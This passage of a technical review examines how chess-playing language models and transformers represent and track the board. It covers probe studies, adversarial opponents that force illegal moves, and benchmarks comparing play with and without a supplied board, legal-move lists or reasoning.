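The 97.2% is also surprising because Vafa and colleagues found random play to be the better training data. But the two studies measure different things. A model of random chess gives dozens of legal moves almost the same probability, so a small increase can make an illegal move the most likely. A model of human chess usually gives one or two moves a much higher probability than the rest, so an illegal move needs a larger increase. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the full set of legal moves with the moves to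 which each model gave more than 1% probability. The two sets matched better for the models trained on random games, as Vafa's results would suggest.

Playing strength may also help the Lichess model avoid illegal moves. Its games against the random opponent were short, probably because it quickly checkmated its opponent, so it had few chances to make an illegal move.

Training on more games helped under every method. With next-token prediction, the random opponent succeeded in 82.3% of games against the Millionbase model, 14.9% against the Stockfish model and 10.7% against the Lichess model. Sampling hurt performance, and the strongest attack from familiar starts succeeded 65.4% of the time when the Lichess model chose each token at random from its four most likely options instead of always taking the top one.

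### Failures beyond the longest training game

Some models played legally for a long time, then started making illegal moves almost as soon as the game passed 150 plies, the length of the longest training games. This happened mainly to models trained on large sets of games to give equal probability to all legal moves. The Lichess version made legal moves 99.98% of the time in test games, but the random opponent forced an error in 91.4% of its games. Those games lasted an average of 132 plies after the ten-ply opening. A model with no preference among legal moves doesn't favor winning ones, so its games continue until they reach the 150-ply limit.

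Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models don't use an abstract board that is independent of the length of the game. GPT-2's architecture offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. It adds a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the text, and if no training game is longer than 150 plies, training never adjusts the vectors for later places. A network that represents the board accurately at ply 150 could still fail at later plies because it has to use these untrained vectors.

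A second set of 24 models supports this explanation. They used the LLaMA architecture, which encodes the distance between tokens by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so it needs no separate vector for each place in the sequence. Some could make legal moves beyond 150 plies, although many failures still clustered there. LLaMA models weren't safer in general. The strongest attack from familiar starts succeeded in 65.9% of games against the next-token Lichess version, compared with about 39% for GPT-2.

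A breakdown near the training length also fits the experiments on shuffled objects. But 150 plies is move 75, far too late to explain an illegal move around move 30.

### The case against the probed board

If a model chooses its moves using the board that a probe reads, then causing errors in the probe's reading should also make the model fail. Balogh and Jelasity tested this with an attack that maximizes the probe's errors. The attack produced many more errors in the probe's reading, but from familiar starts it made the Lichess model fail in only about 6% of games, less often than random moves did.

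Training the probe together with the network should also have helped if the moves depend on the probed board. The table compares the two next-token Lichess models.

| Measure | Next-token prediction only | With board training |
|---|---|---|
| Squares read correctly | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Legal moves in test games | 99.85% | 99.83% |
| Strongest attack succeeds, familiar start | about 39% | about 35% |
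| Strongest attack succeeds, 60 random plies | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| Random opponent succeeds, familiar start | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| Random opponent succeeds, 60 random plies | 49.5% | 34.3% |

Balogh and Jelasity describe the benefit of board training as negligible, which is true of the legal-move rate. But after 60 random plies, the random opponent succeeded about 30% less often against the model with board training. This gain may be specific to this pair of models, since from familiar starts board training slightly increased the random opponent's success against the Stockfish model and the one trained on 10 million random games. Models with a nearly perfect reading of the board still did not play nearly perfectly.

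They also compared gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change in the activations would raise an error fastest. One gradient, g₁, was for the error in the predicted next token and the other, g₂, for the error in the probe's board. The cosine distance between them is

1 − (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The averages for the 24 models ran from 0.966 to 1.000. Changing the activations to improve the board would therefore do almost nothing for the next move.

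Finally, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether the illegal moves that their attack on the probe had produced were legal on the probed board. The moves should have been legal there if the model had chosen them according to that board.

| Training games | Legal on the probed board, next-token only | Legal on the probed board, with board training |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| Random, 10 million | 14.4% | 5.1% |
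| Millionbase, 500,000 | 30.5% | 25.8% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 19.3% | 2.3% |

For the large datasets, most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probed board. The Lichess percentages come from few games, because this attack rarely succeeded against those models. It succeeded in about 45 of the 1,000 games against the Lichess model with board training, so 2.3% is probably a single move. The models trained on 10 million random games show the same pattern, and they failed in more than half of their games. With only 500,000 training games, a quarter or more of the illegal moves would have been legal on the probed board, so a wrong board may well have caused some of them.

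### Reading the board at the wrong layer

Unlike these tests, experiments by Karvonen and by Davis and colleagues edited the board inside a network. The model's moves changed to fit the new board. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Balogh and Jelasity placed their probes after the last layer.

After the last layer, only one calculation remains, which turns the activations into probabilities for the next token. Balogh and Jelasity's models choose from only 71 tokens, so this calculation can respond to at most about 71 of the 768 independent directions in the activations. A board worked out in the middle layers can survive in the other directions, because each layer adds to the activations instead of replacing them. What survives there has no further effect on the move, even if the network used the board earlier to choose it.

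We should therefore expect near-orthogonal gradients at the last layer whether or not the model used the board earlier. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal. In addition, the probes for the models with board training make almost no mistakes on the large datasets, so the gradient of their error is tiny and its direction means little.

Karvonen's own edits suggest the same, since they worked in a middle layer of the 8-layer model but hardly at all in the last. Balogh and Jelasity's separately trained probes also classified fewer squares correctly than Karvonen's (97.3% against 99.6% for the best models). This is consistent with the board representation being partly lost by the last layer, but the models and notation also differed.

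The choice of labels is a less likely explanation. Balogh and Jelasity labeled pieces as white or black, while Karvonen labeled them by whether they belonged to the player to move. White and black labels could give directions that match the network's own less closely. But Davis and colleagues also used white and black labels, and their edits worked.

Later work on Othello also supports the view that models use the board to choose moves. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained each model on games played under more than one set of rules. Probes trained on one rule set could edit the model's internal board under another nearly as well as probes trained on that other set. The models seem to use much the same internal board under different rules, which would be unlikely if the board had no part in choosing moves.

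A network may also compute a board partly because it helps with later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a normal Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training doesn't reward it for computing things at one move that only help with later ones. Probes found much less of the board in the myopic model. That model also trained less stably and never performed as well, which weakens the comparison. But the result suggests that some of what a probe finds in a normal model may not affect the next move.

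However, the choice of layer doesn't invalidate the comparison with the probed board. If most of a model's forced illegal moves are illegal even on the board that remains at the last layer, the network usually had enough information to reject them. That information may have had too little influence on the move, the network may have applied the rules badly, or it may have used a different, less accurate version of the board that the probe didn't read.

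The kinds of illegal moves are consistent with this. The strongest attack tended to produce errors that could also come from misapplying the rules, such as choosing a piece that is blocked or can't answer a check. It less often produced moves from an empty square or moves of an opponent's piece, which would clearly indicate a wrong board. When the next-token models trained on large sets of Stockfish and human games made errors that could come from the rules, most involved pawns. A pawn moves straight ahead but captures diagonally, so what stands on a single square can make the same pawn move routine in one game and illegal in another. A network could play such a move because it is common in human games, even when it represents that square correctly.

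## What happens when the board is supplied or written out

Researchers can also look for the cause of illegal moves by changing the model's input, without examining its internals. If the illegal moves stop once the model is given the correct board, that suggests faulty tracking. If they continue, they have another cause, such as misreading the board, misapplying the rules or failing to give a usable answer. Letting the model reason for longer or training it on chess can serve as similar tests, but each changes several things at once.

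### The same positions with and without a board

In *ChessArena*, language models play one another in four modes. Bullet, Blitz and Standard supply the current board as a FEN, along with the last ten moves. Bullet requires a move with no reasoning, Blitz makes reasoning in the answer optional for ordinary models, and Standard is for models trained to reason at length before answering. Blindfold supplies no board, only the moves of the game in UCI notation, spread over a long conversation. Any mode can also include a list of the legal moves.

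Besides running games, the researchers took 1,000 positions from earlier games, the same ones in every mode, and asked for a single move in each. The table shows how often that move was legal. The results with a board come from Standard mode for the first four models, which reason at length, and from Blitz for the other four, which don't.

| Model | Moves only | Board | Board and legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
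| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.6% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 43.6% | 90.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| o3 | 86.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 71.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 68.4% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.0% | 63.7% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.3% | 64.2% | 89.8% |

Supplying the board eliminated between 54% and 85% of the four reasoning models' illegal moves. Losing track of the board was therefore their main problem in Blindfold mode, and it got worse as games went on. R1's legal moves came after 72 conversation turns on average, and its illegal moves after 112. For o3, the averages were 88 and 129. A turn seems to be one message, or about one ply. Longer games between language models probably also reach stranger positions, so length may not be the only reason for the later errors.

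The other four models did no better with the board, and two did clearly worse. When the researchers read the answers, they found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B mostly continued from the last move in the conversation. In one example, GPT-4.1 had just moved a bishop from f1 to h3 and then moved it on to e6. A piece that has just moved is easy to locate, and moving it straight back is legal unless the opponent has captured it, blocked its path, pinned it or given check. A model can therefore make many legal moves without tracking the other pieces, so doing as well without the board doesn't show that it followed the position from the moves. These models' illegal moves also came no later in the conversation than their legal ones, as we would expect if they weren't using most of it.

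The board helped GPT-4.1 choose better moves. With it, 29.3% of the model's answers were among Stockfish's top three moves, compared with 20.2% without it (Blindfold mode). In live games without a list of legal moves, 18.4% of its attempts were illegal with the board and 34.6% without it, though it played only eight games in Blindfold mode.

Across all the live games, the share of illegal attempts fell from 5.4% in the first 40 moves to 1.9% between moves 80 and 120, which seems to contradict the idea that models lose track as games get longer. *ChessArena* attributes the drop to simpler positions in the endgame. A change in which models were still playing is at least as likely an explanation, because models without a list of legal moves rarely lasted that long. DeepSeek-V3 played 48 games without the list, and all ended early because a player couldn't produce a legal move. Its many illegal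 attempts therefore fall almost entirely in the first 40 moves.

### Writing the board out

A reasoning model can try to make up for a missing board by writing one out. When asked to reconstruct the board for 100 positions in Blindfold mode, R1 got 5% exactly right and Doubao 1%. The test didn't include non-reasoning models. Many answers had the wrong move number at the end of the FEN, which is enough to fail an exact match, so some of the rejected boards may have had every piece on the right square.

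A sample game shows two ways the attempts went wrong. Doubao followed one piece at a time, much like the slow tracing method described earlier. It traced a white knight from g1 to f3, g5, f7 and h8, then repeatedly wrote the moves between f7 and h8. Given the same game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed "a rook/queen on e7", an uncertainty that UCI notation makes more likely. It then recommended moving the piece along the rank to a7, which didn't require settling the question because either a rook or a queen could make that move.

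Both models used their own methods, and neither wrote out the full board after every ply. Writing it out should be easier, but errors carry over from one board to the next. If a model never corrects its mistakes, its board will be correct after 80 plies 45% of the time when each update is 99% reliable, and 92% of the time when each is 99.9% reliable.

*ChessQA* gives a rough idea of how reliably a strong model updates the board. With reasoning, GPT-5 answered 97% of the 1,100 questions about basic rules and boards correctly. These include the 300 questions described earlier that ask for the FEN after 1 to 15 plies. Even if all of GPT-5's mistakes were in this group, it would have answered about 89% of them correctly. At an average of about eight plies per question, that is about 98.5% accuracy per ply, which would give a correct board after 80 plies (move 40) in about 31% of games. The true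 figure is probably higher, because some of the mistakes must have been in the other 800 questions. But near-perfect results over 15 plies don't guarantee a correct board at move 40.

A controlled test would give one model the same games under three conditions: the moves alone, the moves with an instruction to write out the full board after every ply, and the correct board supplied by a program. The difference in performance between the second and third conditions would show how much performance the model loses by copying and updating the board itself.

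### Mistakes with the board in view

When given the board but no list of legal moves, even o3 made an illegal move in 2% of positions, and GPT-4.1 did so in 28%. Some models in the Kaggle tournament also made illegal moves when given the position as a FEN. Since the models had the current board in each case, these mistakes can't come from losing track of the game.

*ChessArena* includes a test that helps separate misreading the board from misapplying the rules. The model sees a FEN and a square, names the piece there and lists its legal moves. GPT-4.1 named the piece correctly 98.0% of the time, but only 89.3% of the moves it listed were legal. So it could usually read a single square but had more trouble applying the rules, which depend on the rest of the board. Qwen3-235B had trouble with both. It named the piece correctly 80.5% of the time, and only about half of the moves it listed were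 legal.

Stronger models also misread boards occasionally. *ChessQA* asked GPT-5 to find every skewer in a position, meaning an attack on a valuable piece with a less valuable one behind it on the same line. The sixth rank of the FEN was "p2bp1Np", which puts a white knight on g6. GPT-5 apparently skipped the "1", which stands for an empty square, and placed the knight on f6. It then reasoned soundly from the wrong position, looking along the f-file from Black's queen on f7, finding a pawn behind the knight and reporting a skewer.

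Wen, Tang and Anderson, who created the benchmark, found three other common errors in GPT-5's answers. The model sometimes misjudged which moves were legal in a tactical line, analyzed a position correctly but gave the wrong final move, or concluded that there was no answer when there was one.

In a test of how much misreading mattered, adding a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%, even though the FEN already contains the same information. Some of the gain may come from copying, because one of the 50 tasks asks for this list. But that task makes up less than 3% of the questions, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere. Trouble reading FEN therefore explains part of these two models' apparent weakness at chess.

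Turning on reasoning raised scores in *ChessQA* by an average of 14.7 percentage points, and GPT-5's score rose from 44.0% to 79.3%. With reasoning, GPT-5 answered nearly all the questions about rules and boards correctly, but it chose the right evaluation of a position from five options only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Models can also do better when given the earlier moves along with the board. In Blitz mode without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 moved legally 68.4% of the time with the FEN alone and 75.4% when the prompt also had moves in PGN. The same moves in UCI notation raised the rate only to 70.2%. The FEN already shows every piece, so the PGN moves added no information about where the pieces stood. They may have helped because they name the pieces, or because the model's training data contains far more chess in that format.

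### Illegal moves and unusable answers

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to track the board. Every turn is a new conversation with no record of the game, and the model has three commands, which show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The opponent chooses its moves at random. Even so, 71.9% of games by non-reasoning models and 24.4% of those by reasoning models ended because the model failed to follow the instructions.

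Across 76 models, 62.1% of those mistakes were responses in which the program couldn't find a valid command, and the other 37.9% were illegal moves. Some models made an illegal move after requesting the list of legal ones. A forfeit is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost track of the board. In *ChessArena*'s live games, too, the program couldn't read 51.1% of o3's attempts in Standard mode, and only 1.6% were illegal moves.

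Another experiment shows how much these formatting problems can lower a model's score. Kolasani and colleagues passed R1's answers, along with two from a weaker model, to a GPT-4.1 model that wrote the final response. R1's score against the random player rose from 32.3% to 62.9%, counting a draw as half a win, and the share of games it completed rose from 62.4% to 100%. The other models probably did not supply the chess skill, because similar teams of only non-reasoning models also completed every game but won none.

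The researchers also varied the information they gave the models, testing o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at low reasoning effort, in 30 games per setup.

| What the model receives | o4-mini's score | Grok 3 Mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing of the board and legal moves, both on request | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| FEN in place of the drawing, legal moves on request | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| FEN, no list of legal moves | 86.7% | 36.7% |
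| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 96.7% | 71.7% |

Without the list of legal moves, o4-mini scored 8.3 points lower than in the second row, which is the fairer baseline because it also uses a FEN. This amounts to two and a half wins in 30 games, too few to be sure of an effect. Kolasani and colleagues write in their main text that o4-mini did better without the list, but they compare it with the first row, where the model saw a drawing made of chess symbols. Grok's drop of 26.6 points is much more convincing evidence of an effect. Its score of 36.7% means it lost at least eight games to an opponent that moves at random. Such an opponent rarely gives checkmate, so Grok almost certainly lost most of those games by failing to produce a legal move, although it had the correct board on every turn.

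### Keeping track of imagined moves

A supplied board shows only the current position. To explain or choose a move, a model usually also has to work out the positions that could follow, without being given boards for them.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to comment on 325 chess moves, giving them each move and the position in FEN notation. A second program broke each comment into small factual claims, and GPT-5.4 checked them with chess software that can look up a square or play out a line.

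Smaller open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggested illegal moves. The leading models mostly avoided mistakes about the current position. But without tools, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote lines of play that sounded reasonable but became inconsistent after several moves.

Calculating ahead from a supplied board is the same task as tracking a game, except that the model starts from a FEN and chooses the moves itself. Suppose a model considers 4. dxe5 Nxe5 5. Nxe5 in the example position from the first section, with White's knight on f3 and Black's on c6. Black's knight has left c6 and White has captured it on e5, but the FEN in the prompt still shows it on c6. A model that reads the old board at this point might mistakenly suggest that Black recapture with that knight.

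Even checking whether a move exposes the player's own king requires the model to consider the board after the move as well as before it. This may be one reason why models still make moves that ignore a check when they have a FEN.

Access to chess tools cut GPT-5.4's share of false claims from 22.0% to 9.2% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 20.8% to 13.4%. The tools include Stockfish's analysis, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to better tracking. But as we would expect from better tracking, illegal moves and misplaced pieces largely disappeared, and most of the remaining errors were about whether a tactic works. The tools didn't increase the share of expert commentators' ideas that GPT-5.4 covered (44.6% without tools, 44.0% with them).

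The error rates are approximate. Strong amateur players agreed with the GPT-5.4 judge on about three-quarters of a sample of claims. They usually agreed when the judge marked a claim false but often disagreed when it marked one true, so the models probably made more mistakes than the judge counted.

### Training a language model on chess

*ChessArena* also describes how researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to play better. They first fine-tuned it on conversations about chess and on reasoning from games in the arena. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries moves and a program rewards the good ones. A tenth of the reward was for the right format, three-tenths for a legal move and the rest for a move among Stockfish's best. When they rewarded only the best moves, training collapsed, probably because the model earned a reward too rarely to learn from it.

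When given the board but no list of legal moves, the original model chose a legal move in 9.8% of the test positions. This rose to 66.3% after fine-tuning and 87.6% after reinforcement learning. The trained model correctly named the piece on a given square only 79.0% of the time, and just over half of the moves it listed for that piece were legal. It had learned to choose legal moves much better than to describe the board, which it hadn't been trained to do.

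The improvement was also less reliable in real games. Without the list, only 69.3% of the trained model's attempts were legal. It lost nine of its 16 games, all by failing to produce a legal move, after an average of six moves. Since it had the board on every turn, forgetting a long game can't explain these early losses. The researchers suggest that the model may still depend on memorization. They trained it on one position at a time with the board supplied and report no results for it in Blindfold mode, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of training improves tracking.

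Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) note in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that fine-tuning language models on chess has produced only modest playing strength. Their model, Queen, instead joins a language model with 3 billion parameters to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network reads a FEN, represents each of the 64 squares separately and plays at a nearly superhuman level by itself. Added attention layers let the language model use the network's activations as it writes.

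At first the language model couldn't interpret those activations. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the connecting layers in four stages, with questions about:

- which pieces stand where
- which moves, captures and checks are possible
- where the pieces stand after one to eight further moves
- which moves and attacks are possible in that later position

The last two stages train the model to track imagined moves. The researchers gave each square and piece type its own token because the original tokenizer split square names inconsistently.

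After this training and some example explanations, the model still recommended weak and illegal moves. It had an expert's representation of the correct board but still had to learn to use it. The researchers then had the model suggest three moves, analyze the position after each one and combine the results into a single explanation, which they trained it to write directly. Over seven rounds of this, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201.

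Every version of Queen had the engine's network, so the 915-point rise measures the effect of further training, not the value of the network. Queen plays very well, but it needs a new FEN for every position, so it avoids rather than solves the problem of tracking the board from the moves.

### What each remedy leaves unrepaired

A list of legal moves nearly eliminates illegal moves, but it can hide that a model doesn't know the position. In *ChessArena*, all four reasoning models moved legally at least 94% of the time when given the list, with or without a board. But the board still improved their moves. R1 found one of Stockfish's top three moves in 32.7% of positions with both the board and the list, and in 22.7% with the list and the earlier moves but no board. For o3, the figures were 58.7% and 46.9%.

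| Remedy | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Current board on every turn | Most of the illegal moves that reasoning models make from move lists alone | Misread FENs, mistakes about the rules, and errors in imagined lines |
| List of legal moves | Nearly all illegal moves | Weak choices by a model that doesn't know the position |
| Plain list of pieces | Some misreading of FEN | Mistakes about the rules and poor judgment |
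| Longer reasoning | Most errors on a supplied board and over short sequences of moves | Reconstructing the board late in a long game |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a supplied board | Many illegal moves on such boards | Unreliable play in full games, with no test of tracking |
| Chess engine's network, with further training | Weak play from a supplied board | Following a game from its moves alone |
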